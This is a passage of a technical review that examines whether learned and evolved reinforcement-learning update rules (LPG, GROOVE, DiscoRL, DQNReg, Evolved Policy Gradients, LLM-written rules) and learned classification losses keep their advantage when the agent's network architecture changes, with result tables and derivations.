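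Two further details weaken the claim that the agent was held out. First, Oh and colleagues chose the final rule and the agent's settings by performance on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing. The type of agent used in the test therefore helped determine which rule they tested, and only the other 55 games were new. LPG still learned slowly on Breakout. Second, they added a baseline for the Atari runs. The agent's network received an extra output $f_\theta(s)$, trained to predict $\hat\pi$, and the policy update used $\hat\pi - f_\theta(s)$ instead of $\hat\pi$. This improved results only slightly, but the Atari update was no longer exactly the one the search had optimised.

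A cleaner test would have used the Atari network on the grid worlds and compared LPG with A2C using the same network. If LPG had kept its lead there, the games would have been the most likely reason it lost that lead on Atari. Oh and colleagues did find that transfer to Atari improved as they added search environments, especially a group of simple ones with delayed rewards. Four of the five environments in that group used tables, and the fifth used a network with 16 units, so this improvement probably had little to do with training on a wider range of networks.

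### GROOVE: a search without neural-network agents

Jackson and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of games matters. Their method, GROOVE, keeps LPG's design but changes how the search selects grid-world levels. After an agent finishes training on a level, GROOVE compares its return with that of an agent trained by A2C on the same level. The search is more likely to reuse levels where A2C does much better, because the rule still has room to improve on them.

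Every agent in this search was a table updated by SGD with a learning rate of 40. Jackson and colleagues then used networks with two dense layers of 64 units for tests on Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games, and the same convolutional architecture as Oh and colleagues for full Atari. Both networks used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005. The tests therefore changed the network, the optimizer and the games at the same time.

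In a table, each state has its own entries, so updating one state leaves the others unchanged. If the table stores logits, the Jacobian $J$ is the identity matrix. In a network, states share weights, so an update for one state also changes the outputs for many others. A search that uses only tables therefore does not select against rules that would cause harmful interference between states in a network.

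GROOVE nevertheless transferred better than ordinary LPG. Over five seeds, its mean score was higher than LPG's on 39 Atari games, lower on 17 and tied on Montezuma's Revenge. Both searches used tabular agents and both tests used the same networks, so the agents' architecture cannot explain the difference. Tuning probably doesn't explain it either, because Jackson and colleagues fine-tuned the agents' settings with LPG, which would have favoured LPG if anything.

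They also searched for LPG rules on sets of random levels of different sizes. Performance on Min-Atar rose with the number of levels, but five handcrafted levels produced a better rule than 64 random ones. Better training games therefore improved results on networks that the search never used. Some of LPG's weakness on Atari must come from its small set of training games, and it is unclear how much comes from the change from tables to networks.

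GROOVE's lead over LPG was less consistent on Procgen, a benchmark of procedurally generated games, where it did better on two of four games and worse on one. Jackson and colleagues chose these four because A2C could learn them, whereas it failed on most of the benchmark. On Atari, both learned rules performed worse than the best hand-designed methods.

### Rules that keep a hand-designed value estimate

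LPG learns its own substitute for a value function. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) presents MetaGenRL, which instead learns an objective $L_\alpha(\tau, \pi_\phi, V)$ that takes a conventional value function $V$ as input, along with a stretch of play $\tau$ and the policy $\pi_\phi$. The search trains a population of agents, each with its own environment, store of past play, policy, and critic that estimates the value of each action. The policy learns by following the gradient of $L_\alpha$, while the critic learns in the usual way from the difference between successive value estimates. The search improves $L_\alpha$ by differentiating the critic's value estimate through the policy's update.

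After the search, the frozen objective trains a randomly initialised agent in a new environment. As Oh and colleagues point out, MetaGenRL is designed for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint, and it transferred between simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It transferred more widely than some earlier learned objectives, such as Evolved Policy Gradients, which transferred only to similar tasks. Robots with different sensors and joints need different input and output layers, so part of the network changes with the task. We learn little from such a test about whether the objective would work with a different optimizer or a much larger network. MetaGenRL also kept agent settings, including the learning rate, fixed during the search, which makes its objective more likely to compensate for that particular rate.

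Learned Policy Optimisation, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns an even smaller part of the algorithm. It starts from the same problem as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard hand-designed method. PPO reuses each batch of play for several gradient steps, and the policy may move too far from the one that produced the data. The ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

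measures how far the probability of a move has changed. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the move turned out than expected. PPO normally stops increasing the probability of a good move once $r$ exceeds about 1.2.

In Learned Policy Optimisation, the agent maximises $rA - f(r,A)$, where the penalty $f$ is a small neural network found by evolution. Lu and colleagues then studied the shape of this network and wrote down a formula that reproduces its main features. They called the resulting method Discovered Policy Optimisation. Its closed form is

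$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((r-1)A-\alpha\tanh\frac{(r-1)A}{\alpha}\big) & \text{if } A\ge 0,\\[4pt] \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A\log r-\beta\tanh\frac{A\log r}{\beta}\big) & \text{if } A<0,\end{cases}$$

with α = 2 and β = 0.6.

For a good move with $A$ = 1, the penalty gradually weakens the push towards a higher probability. The gradient with respect to $r$ is still 99% of its initial size at $r$ = 1.2, where PPO cuts it to zero, and 42% at $r$ = 3. For a bad move with $A$ = −1, the downward push shrinks to zero when the probability has fallen to about 56% of its old value. Below that, the objective pushes the probability back up.

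This interface is useful when the network changes because the penalty responds to how far the network's outputs move. At the first gradient step on a batch, $r$ is 1 and the penalty has no effect, so the size of the step depends on the optimizer and the network. At later steps, $r$ measures the movement so far, and if an unfamiliar network has moved too far, the penalty grows and limits further movement in the same direction. PPO's hand-designed clipping provides similar protection, so this protection isn't a benefit of automated search as such.

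Jackson and colleagues describe the evolved objective as transferring from continuous control to Min-Atar. Choosing among a few buttons requires a different kind of policy output than applying forces, so this test again changed the network and the environment together. The evolved objective is a formula with two constants, which leaves less room to encode the peculiarities of one network than LPG's 256-unit LSTM has. That is a reason to expect better transfer, but because both changed at once, the test cannot confirm that simplicity was responsible.

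### DiscoRL changes the size of the network on the same games

DiscoRL follows LPG's plan on a much larger scale. LPG produces one number for the chosen move, whereas DiscoRL produces a target distribution over the agent's moves, along with targets for the agent's predictions. DiscoRL's update rule also keeps a memory from one update to the next throughout an agent's training, while LPG's LSTM starts again with every stretch of play.

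A new agent can in principle have any architecture, as long as it produces the many outputs the rule requires. The agent that Luo (2026) used to study the rule in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* outputs a policy, 600 numbers for predictions whose meaning was discovered, a conventional value estimate spread over 601 bins, and further predictions for each possible action. These last predictions come from an LSTM with 128 units inside the agent. If a researcher replaces the layers that process observations but keeps this LSTM, the new network still contains a familiar component.

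Oh and colleagues found the first version of their rule, Disco57, by searching on the 57 Atari games. They then added the ProcGen games and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks, to find Disco103. The agents in the search were convolutional networks that learned from images, as Gaspard notes, and their training runs lasted 20 to 200 million steps. Disco57 reached its best performance after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total.

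The 2025 *Nature* article on DiscoRL reports an interquartile mean of 13.86 for Disco57 on Atari. This is the average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score. The agents in this evaluation had larger networks than those used to discover the rule but played the same 57 games. So, unlike LPG's Atari result, this score shows the rule working with larger networks on familiar games, and it is high enough to rule out a general collapse in performance at that size.

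The score alone doesn't reveal the transfer gap, which depends on how the rule and a tuned baseline compare at both network sizes.

The article's extended data come closer to isolating the agent's settings. One check varies the size of the network, and another varies the replay ratio, which sets the mix of stored and new play in each training batch. Tests that change one factor at a time are uncommon in work on discovered reinforcement-learning rules. These checks support the more general claim by Oh and colleagues that DiscoRL can train agents with many more parameters, and on much more data, than those in the search. However, changing a network's size doesn't test other families, such as Transformers or purely dense networks, which would process the image differently.

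The remaining tests by Oh and colleagues changed the agent network and the environment together. They applied Disco57 to ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both versions of DiscoRL to Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not used in either search. Observations and available actions differ greatly across these environments, so at least the first and last layers of the agent had to change with the task. The good results are evidence that DiscoRL is useful beyond its training games, but they don't separate how well it handles new networks from how well it handles new games.

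### Small dense agents with the released rule

Because Google DeepMind published the weights of Disco103, other researchers can train their own agents with the frozen rule. Gaspard compared it with GREMLIN, a rule found by a much smaller search on randomly generated games. The agents had two dense layers of 64 units, and for the four Atari games in the comparison they received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of images. Five agents per task trained for 4 million steps. The table gives their mean final returns and those of DQN, a hand-designed method that learns to estimate the value of each action.

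| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

These small dense networks clearly learned under Disco103 on most tasks. Disco103 beat the untrained rule by a wide margin on Acrobot and LunarLander, where the environment and the agent were both new. The search that produced Disco103 had included all four Atari games, but with convolutional agents that learned from images, so the games were the same here while the network, its observations and the length of training changed.

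Disco103's results against DQN were mixed. Its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the spread between agents, and its lead on Qbert was more substantial but came from agents whose scores varied widely. On Breakout, Disco103 barely did better than the untrained rule. DQN learned Breakout from the same bytes with the same two layers of 64 units, so neither the inputs nor a network of that size made learning impossible.

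The unfamiliar architecture might have caused the failure, but there are other possible causes. All agents trained by learned rules used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, and Gaspard warns that an unsuitable rate or too little capacity can limit a useful rule. Capacity could be a particular problem because the 64 units had to support 600 predictions as well as the policy. Training was also short. Disco103's mean on Qbert rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after 4 million, so it was still improving well into the run.

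The comparison with GREMLIN suggests that other differences between rules can matter more than whether the search used a similar network. GREMLIN's search used the same kind of small dense agent as the test, with only the input and output sizes changing between tasks, while Disco103's search used convolutional agents. Disco103 still had a higher mean return on five of the six tasks. Even on the sixteen generated games from GREMLIN's own search, with two agents per game, GREMLIN scored higher than Disco103 on only nine.

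GREMLIN's search used the right kind of agent, but that evidently didn't make up for its other disadvantages. The search lasted 225 million steps, about 1/150 as many as Disco57's, and used 16 games instead of 103. The two searches differed in almost every respect, so the result doesn't show that matching the network is unimportant. Measuring the value of matching would require two searches of equal size on the same games, one with dense agents and one with convolutional agents.

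### Learning rates, memory and a failure on Pong

Luo tested Disco103 on agents with two dense layers of 512 units, mostly in Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. These agents learned well. On a larger version of the game, they reached a normalised score of 0.974 with a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.995 with a rate of 0.0003, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. The lower rate took about 500,000 steps, compared with 133,000 for the higher rate, to reach a threshold that Luo set for each run from that run's own results. The 33-fold difference in learning rate affected training speed much more than the final score, at least in this easy game.

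The memory that Disco103 carries between updates may contribute to this kind of robustness. Luo multiplied all rewards in Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. With its memory intact, the rule scored at least 0.8 across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule scored at least 0.8 only for factors from 1 to 1,000. In the larger game, at the original reward scale, resetting the memory lowered the score from 0.974 to 0.790, while freezing the memory after 400 updates lowered the score only to 0.951.

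A rule that gathers information about the agent during training could, in principle, also adjust to an unfamiliar network. LPG has much less opportunity to do so because it starts each stretch of play with an empty memory. But Luo's intervention changed the rewards, not the architecture. A rule that adjusts well to larger rewards won't necessarily adjust well to a new architecture, because larger rewards change the values the network has to fit, while a new architecture changes how the network's outputs respond to an update.

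In the same research, all 30 runs on full Atari Pong stayed near the lowest possible score, although Pong is one of the games from the search. After a million steps, Luo passed 18 fixed observations through an agent's network and found that every unit in the first layer output zero. If those units are inactive on all inputs, later layers receive no information about the screen, and the first layer's weights receive no gradient that could help them recover.

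An incorrect copy of the rule seems unlikely to explain the failure, because Luo checked the new implementation against the original code on shared inputs and the rule's outputs agreed to within about two parts in 100,000. Updates that were too large for this network, or a problem in how the agent processed its images, could have silenced the first layer. Luo treats the case as needing a separate diagnosis of the network and its optimisation. The agents learned nothing even though the network had all the required outputs, so the phrase "any architecture with the right outputs" can mislead.

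### Longer training can reverse the comparison

A poor result on a new agent may also reflect a short training run. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, applied Disco103 to tasks in which several agents learn together. In three simple environments, Disco103 did worse than MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, in all 24 pairs of runs. The number of learners, the tasks and the networks all differed from those in DiscoRL's search, so this result alone is weak evidence about the cause.

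For two other tasks, Luo and Li searched over three learning rates and three strengths of the term that encourages exploration, then tested the selected settings on new seeds. Tuning helped MAPPO more on average, although the evidence was weak for one of the tasks. It hardly changed Disco103's results, so a poor learning rate, within the range they tried, doesn't explain Disco103's behaviour on these tasks.

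Training length made a much bigger difference. In a navigation task where agents have to reach separate goals, Disco103 was far behind MAPPO after 131,000 steps. When Luo and Li extended training to about 1.05 million steps, with the same task and kind of agent, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, with a mean team return of 1.83 against 1.74 over twelve paired sets of runs. This is plausible because the search that produced Disco103 used runs of at least 20 million steps, in which fast progress over the first 100,000 would have mattered little.

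However, the reversal depends on the measure. After the longer training, all agents in a team were at their goals in 68% of cases with Disco103 and 95% with MAPPO. Disco103's agents apparently learned to get close to the goals, which earns reward, without reliably occupying them. The two methods also used networks of different widths and stored past play differently. Luo and Li ran controls for some of these differences. In one, widening the policy from 128 to 512 units changed the results only modestly. That control appears to concern MAPPO's network, so it tests the strength of the baseline, not whether Disco103 works with a wider agent network.

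## Do evolved and machine-written reinforcement-learning objectives work outside the search?

The rules in LPG and DiscoRL are neural networks with too many weights to read. Other searches look for formulas or code, and several of their results have worked in environments not used in the search. However, researchers have rarely changed only the agent's network. The clearest such test, from 2018, used a neural loss, which still trained other networks, but less well.

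### How evolution searches over losses

DQN trains a network to output a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in position $s$, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value. After a move with reward $r$, the target for this value is

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{targ}}(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next position and $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is a recent copy of the network that stays fixed between refreshes. The loss is $\delta^2$, with $\delta = Q(s,a) - Y$.

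Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for better losses of this kind by writing each candidate as a graph. Input nodes hold the position, action, reward, next position and discount factor, and parameter nodes hold network weights. Operation nodes combine the outputs of other nodes, for example by subtracting one from another or taking a maximum, and the last node gives the loss. Every output has a type, such as a number, a list or an action, which rules out meaningless steps like taking the logarithm of an action. The types also let the same graph work with any number of sensors or actions.

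The search keeps a population of 300 graphs. At each step it picks 25 at random, copies the best one, and replaces one operation in the copy with a random one. The modified copy then replaces the oldest member of the population. To score a graph, the search trains an agent with it in several environments and averages the return over all training episodes, so the score depends on how fast the agent learns as well as how well it performs at the end.

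Without filtering, most of these training runs would be wasted. The search first compared each new graph's outputs on ten random inputs with those of earlier graphs. By the end, about 70% of new graphs matched an earlier one. The rest had to learn CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, before moving on to harder environments, and about 40% failed. With these filters, Co-Reyes and colleagues searched through roughly 20,000 graphs in three days on 300 processors.

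### DQNReg charges the agent for every step

One search that started from DQN's loss produced DQNReg:

$$L_{\text{DQNReg}} = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a).$$

The extra term pushes value estimates down, and Co-Reyes and colleagues interpret it as a regulariser against DQN's tendency to overestimate. Its exact effect follows from the gradient. Since $Y$ counts as a constant during the update,

$$\nabla_\theta L = (2\delta + 0.1)\,\nabla_\theta Q = 2\big(Q - (Y - 0.05)\big)\nabla_\theta Q.$$

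This is the gradient of ordinary DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward, so DQNReg is DQN with a small penalty for each step, whatever network computes $Q$.

DQNReg's underestimation accumulates because each target includes the estimated value of the next position, which is also too low. In a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the true value twenty steps from the goal is about 0.83, but the reductions accumulated over those steps lower the estimate to about −0.08. This fits the measurements by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which DQNReg's estimates stayed well below the true values and didn't converge to them.

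Low estimates can still help, because the maximum in $Y$ favours whichever action the network overrates. Suppose two actions are both worth 1 and each estimate is off by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The higher estimate is then 1.1 in three cases out of four and 0.9 in the other, for an average of 1.05. A penalty of 0.05 cancels this overestimate almost exactly. For a more accurate network with errors of ±0.02, the overestimate is only 0.01, and the same penalty overcorrects. The best size of the penalty thus depends partly on the inner learner, even though the formula does not refer to it.

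The effect also depends on the environment. Some of the grid worlds contain lava, which ends the game with no reward. Stepping into it incurs the penalty only once, so the move has a value of −0.05, higher than the −0.08 for walking twenty steps to the goal. A perfectly trained DQNReg agent would therefore choose the lava. DQNReg learned quickly in the lava world that Co-Reyes and colleagues tried, but that room is only five squares wide, with the goal a few steps away.

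The search scores suggest that DQNReg's constant needn't be exact. The search that found DQNReg scored each objective by adding up its normalised returns over four environments. Constants of 0.1 and 0.2 both scored about 3.91, a constant of 1 scored 2.80, and plain DQN scored 2.28.

### From dense networks to Atari screens

All agents in the search had two dense layers of 256 units and used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. The search that produced DQNReg used CartPole and three small grid worlds with keys, doors and moving obstacles. Co-Reyes and colleagues then used DQNReg to train the same kind of agent in other grid worlds and control tasks, where it matched or beat DQN and its variant double DQN almost everywhere. These tests show that the loss works in new environments, but the learner was nearly the same as in the search.

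The Atari test did change it. The agents had the convolutional network from the original DQN work and played from the screen.

| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |
| Asteroids | 2,390 | 2,098 | 735 | 1,365 |
| Boxing | 100.0 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 88.0 |
| Bowling | 80.5 | 40.1 | 68.1 | 50.4 |

Co-Reyes and colleagues kept the factor of 0.1 and the learning rate. They refreshed the target copy every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 and spread the agent's initial exploration over a million steps instead of the 100,000 used in the grid worlds. They also reported the best snapshot from each training run.

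DQNReg had the highest score in all four games, so it can train a convolutional network. The size of its lead is harder to interpret because Co-Reyes and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the papers that introduced them, and the training settings may have differed. Four games are also a small sample of Atari.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the network architecture. One set of tests changes the environment and keeps the architecture, and the Atari test changes both. A test that changed only the architecture would have been easy to run, because the grid worlds provide each position as a small grid with three numbers per square. Co-Reyes and colleagues flattened this grid into a list for their dense network, but a convolutional network could have used the grid directly.

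### A neural loss on other policy networks

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran the test that is missing for DQNReg, but on a very different kind of loss. Their loss is a neural network that processes the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, including its observations, actions and action probabilities. Evolution strategies adjust the network's weights, using 256 agents in parallel. On several tasks the finished loss doesn't receive the rewards, because the observations are enough to indicate what the agent should be doing.

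The search used policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units. One of its tasks was RandomWalker, in which a simulated robot walks with different body mass, friction and gravity in each run. With the original network, agents learned to walk faster under the learned loss than under PPO. Houthooft and colleagues then kept the task and the loss but varied the policy's number of layers, number of units and activation function. Agents with the new networks still learned to walk to some degree, but not as well as those with the original.

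Since the task stayed the same, the drop must come from the change of network. It is less clear how much of the drop counts as a transfer gap, because Houthooft and colleagues compared the new networks with the original one under the same loss, and some of the new networks might have done worse under PPO too.

A possible but untested cause is that the loss controls how much the policy changes. Houthooft and colleagues found that its updates mostly changed the policy less than those of a randomly initialised loss, with occasional large spikes, and that the size of these changes depended on the agent's history. The same gradient can move the policy by different amounts in different networks, so a pattern of small and large steps that suits one network may not suit another.

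The loss was also sensitive to training length. The search on a hopping robot used 128 policy updates. When Houthooft and colleagues continued training to 1,536 updates, performance declined after the first 128 and eventually crashed. They fixed this by starting every agent in the search from a randomly chosen policy trained in an earlier round, so that the search also covered later stages of learning. The problem therefore came from the range of training in the search, not from the neural form of the loss alone.

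### Curiosity programs and actor-critic losses

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that change the rewards but not PPO's loss. These curiosity programs give the agent an extra reward for exploring. They limited each program to seven operations and scored it by how many squares an agent visited in a grid world.

The best program uses five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the position that follows it, and it rewards the agent when the predictions for two successive positions differ strongly. Each program specifies only that a network turns a position into features or predictions. The software builds a convolutional network if the position is an image and a dense one if it is a list of numbers.

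This made it possible to move programs from the image-based grid world to a lunar lander, a swinging two-link arm and two simulated robots. On a four-legged robot, the 16 best programs earned average returns of about 67 to 80, compared with 67 to 99 for published curiosity methods and negative returns for constant or random bonuses. Both ranges span one standard deviation either side of the mean. The programs also did about as well as the published methods on a hopping robot.

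The network inside the program changed from convolutional to dense without obvious harm, but the environment changed at the same time. Alet and colleagues used PPO throughout, so the results don't show whether the programs would help agents that learn with DQN. The lunar lander environment is only partly new, because the formula that mixes curiosity with the ordinary reward came from a search on it.

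*Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (Garau-Luis, Miao and colleagues, 2022) introduces MetaPG, which evolves losses represented as graphs of up to 80 nodes. The search starts from SAC (soft actor-critic), a hand-designed method for continuous control. MetaPG scores each loss on the training environment and on altered versions of it, for instance with a longer pole or more friction. The main experiments all used the same policy architecture, two layers of 256 units, so they provide little evidence about how the losses work with other networks.

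An evolved loss can lose its advantage when only the environment changes. A loss evolved on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, beat tuned SAC there by 15% in performance, after a penalty for variation between runs. A loss evolved on a humanoid robot did 17% worse than SAC on Ant. Both losses had been tuned for Ant after the search. Garau-Luis and colleagues note that without such tuning, evolved losses sometimes fail to beat SAC in new environments. If the Ant test had also used a new network, the whole drop in performance could easily have been blamed on the network.

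### Update rules written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole section of a program and keep it working, whereas random mutation of a graph changes one operation at a time, so searches that use language models can produce much longer rules. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to write complete training procedures. To encourage unusual ideas, the search banned standard ones, including value targets that build on the network's own estimates.

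The search ran for ten generations and trained every candidate 25 times, with five random seeds in each of five environments. The two best rules, both from GPT-5.2, rely on planning. The first, CG-FPD, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the policy to imitate the plans. The second, DF-CWP-CP, differentiates through such a model's predictions to improve the policy directly. The table gives the mean of the best returns reached during training in the five environments that the search did not use.

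| Environment | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −2.67 | −5.43 | −3.15 | −2.05 |
| Swimmer | 247.5 | 219.8 | 95.0 | 87.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 1,604 | 1,298 | 3,163 | 4,595 |
| Pusher | −27.2 | −39.9 | −25.5 | −25.5 |

Both rules did far better than PPO and SAC on Swimmer and far worse on Walker2d. The scores somewhat overstate how well the new rules work. The search did not use these environments, but Sygkounas and colleagues later tuned the rules' internal constants on them and reported the best result for each. Performance also often fell after its peak.

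Every agent, in the search and in the tests, had the same policy network architecture, two layers of 256 tanh units, and used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. Sygkounas and colleagues fixed these so that differences in performance would come from the update rule. This is sensible for comparing rules, but it leaves their dependence on the network untested. CG-FPD might work well with a new policy network, since imitating a plan is ordinary supervised learning. But it also relies on a learned model of the environment, a second network whose size and form could matter.

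In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model modify working programs for SAC, PPO and DQN. The model could rewrite up to five parts, such as how observations are encoded and the loss for the value estimates. The final programs beat the originals in all 26 combinations of task and method.

The gains from evolution depended heavily on the starting program. Li and colleagues ran the SAC search twice on nine simulated-robot tasks, once from their own implementation and once from stronger public ones with the same network size and settings. The median gain was 20% from their own code and 2.6% from the public code. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, evolution raised the return of their own program from 5,094 to 9,054, while the public program reached 11,002 before any evolution. Many of the changes seem to have compensated for weaknesses in their implementation, much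 as a learned loss can compensate for a bad learning rate. Moving the evolved changes from one implementation into the other would test this directly.

Li and colleagues took four finished SAC programs, each evolved on one task, and used each to train agents on the other eight tasks. Three programs improved performance on six or seven of the eight. The fourth, evolved on a two-legged walking task, improved performance on only two and lowered the normalised score on a four-legged task by 0.67, from a baseline of 0.93. That program contained hard-coded thresholds that changed its behaviour after a fixed number of steps.

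Li and colleagues recommend writing schedules in terms of $t/T$, the fraction of training completed, instead of the step number $t$. This is good advice for runs of different lengths, but the experiment doesn't test it because all the runs in this comparison lasted a million steps, so $t$ and $t/T$ differed only by a constant factor. The thresholds may have failed because agents learn at different speeds on different tasks, in which case a threshold at 30% of training would have failed too. Something else in the fourth program could also be responsible, since there was only one program per source task.

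### Training changes retried on a deeper language model

Coding agents can also search for improvements to ordinary language-model training. In a project called autoresearch, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run about 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent found 20 changes that shortened training, and applying them together to a larger model made its training 11% faster.

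The blog post *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24, and that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Some changes altered the network, such as adding a missing scaling factor to the attention layers and improving the initialisation. Others adjusted AdamW's running averages and the schedule for weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights. All the changes reportedly still helped in the deeper model.

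This is a change of learner on the same kind of task, and the success is useful because optimizer settings that suit a small network often need adjusting for a larger one. The change is small, though, since both models are Transformers and the larger one is only twice as deep. According to the blog post, the project was not a controlled study. The 11% alone also doesn't show how much of the benefit was lost in the transfer, because that depends on the gain on the small model. If the same changes had saved 20% there, for example, almost half of the benefit would have been lost.

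### Do short formulas transfer better?

DQNReg has one constant, while the loss in *Evolved Policy Gradients* has thousands of weights. If a loss transfers better when it is less able to fit one learner's quirks, DQNReg should have the advantage. The results seem consistent with this, but the two tests made different comparisons. DQNReg did well against other methods on new games with a convolutional network, while the neural loss performed worse than before on the same task after its policy network changed. DQNReg's advantage might also have shrunk with the new network if the games had stayed the same.

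The two losses also take different inputs. DQNReg uses only values, rewards and the discount factor. The neural loss takes raw observations, so it can't be used on a robot with a different number of sensors. LPG's rule is also a neural network, but it doesn't take observations, and it trained much larger networks on Atari. Perhaps a rule's inputs matter more than its length. The comparison of search methods by Goldie, Wang and colleagues, which includes both formulas and neural rules, is more informative on this point than any comparison across separate papers.

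There is a formal version of the argument. If a search chooses among $K$ candidates, the $\ln(1/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's bound becomes $\ln(K/\delta)$, so a smaller set of candidates gives a tighter guarantee. Suppose we generously count only a million possible changes to DQN as simple as DQNReg. With four environments and δ = 0.05, the bound allows the true failure rate to exceed the measured one by

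$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(10^6/0.05)}{2\cdot 4}} \approx 1.45,$$

which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. Reducing this to 0.1 would take about 840 randomly drawn environments. Garau-Luis and colleagues estimate that graphs of 60 nodes can express about $10^{300}$ losses, and for a set of that size the number rises to about 35,000. Even then, the bound would cover only the kinds of learner that the search had sampled.

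Short formulas have picked up quirks of the searches that produced them. When Co-Reyes and colleagues started from random graphs and used only CartPole, the search found DQN's loss without the discount factor. This shorter formula worked because leaving out the discount factor did not hurt performance on CartPole. When they added the lunar lander task, the search recovered the discount factor. A preference for short formulas would have made this mistake more likely.

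One of the losses in MetaPG adds a single operation, an arctangent applied to the squared error, which limits the size of the gradients. Garau-Luis and colleagues explain that, with a fixed number of training episodes, this acts like early stopping and so reduces overfitting to the training environment. The benefit therefore depends partly on the training length.

The search's score may also be the same for a simple rule and a complicated one. Co-Reyes and colleagues ran ten repeats of a search like the one that found DQNReg. Four runs reached the highest score. Two of them found DQNReg again, and the other two found formulas that were harder to interpret. Since their scores were equal, any of the four results might have been the one published.

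One advantage of a short formula is that people can analyse it before training anything. Two lines of algebra reduce DQNReg to a penalty of 0.05 per step, which makes it easy to predict that DQNReg will do badly in a large room full of lava or when rewards are very small. Finding a comparable weakness in a neural loss usually means training agents until one fails.

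## Do learned losses for classification and regression survive a change of network?

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data, so changing its network also changes the data. In supervised learning, researchers can change only the network and keep the same labelled examples. Some evolved classification losses have kept a small advantage over cross-entropy on networks that were not used in the search, while others have lost it. However, most of these tests also changed the optimizer or the training schedule.

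Raymond writes that learned losses can be "trivially transferred to new models and tasks". The code is easy to transfer, since replacing one loss with another takes a line or two, but a learned loss may not keep its advantage over cross-entropy on a new model or task.

### ML3 and its test on four architectures

Bechtle and colleagues call their method ML3. For supervised tasks, the learned loss is a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which takes a prediction and the right answer as input. The inner learner takes one gradient step with this loss. An ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_T$, such as squared error, then measures the updated learner, and the search follows the gradient back to the learned loss's parameters φ:

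$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_T = \nabla_f \mathcal{L}_T\;\nabla_{\theta_{\text{new}}} f\;\nabla_\phi \theta_{\text{new}}.$$

The last factor describes how φ affects the updated weights. It contains the learning rate and the learner's Jacobian, so the search adjusts the loss to a particular learner even though the loss does not take the learner's weights as input.

In the supervised tests, a loss learned on one sine curve or one pair of digits trained learners on other curves and digits faster than the ordinary loss did. These tests used the same network as the search. The learning rate was fixed at 0.001 for both losses, so the learned loss may have been faster partly because it produced larger steps.

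The evidence for the architecture claim comes from reinforcement learning. Bechtle and colleagues learned a loss with a two-layer policy network, then used it to train four architectures with different numbers of layers. The tasks were reaching a goal with a two-link arm and running to a goal with a four-legged robot. Performance varied only mildly between architectures compared with the spread between tasks, which is good evidence that the loss still works when depth changes. However, they report neither the layer sizes nor each architecture's margin over PPO, so the transfer gap is unknown.

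### EvoMAL on new data with the same network

EvoMAL, by Raymond and colleagues, searches for a loss in two stages. It evolves a population of 25 formulas over 50 generations, combining 12 operations such as logarithms and square roots. Each formula that doesn't duplicate an earlier one is turned into a small network with a weight on every connection, and 250 gradient steps tune these weights, much as in ML3. "Model-agnostic" in the method's name means the search can use any network trained by gradient descent, but in the main experiments, each loss trained the same kind of network used to find it.

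On California house prices, the learned regression losses reduced the mean squared error from 0.233 to 0.172, but on Boston house prices they did slightly worse than the squared-error loss. Neither result involved a new network, so it remains unclear whether learned regression losses survive a change of network.

Raymond and colleagues took the best loss that each method had found for a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to train the same network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The table gives error rates in percent.

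| Network | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, EvoMAL | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, EvoMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.44 | 14.37 | 52.62 | 53.24 |
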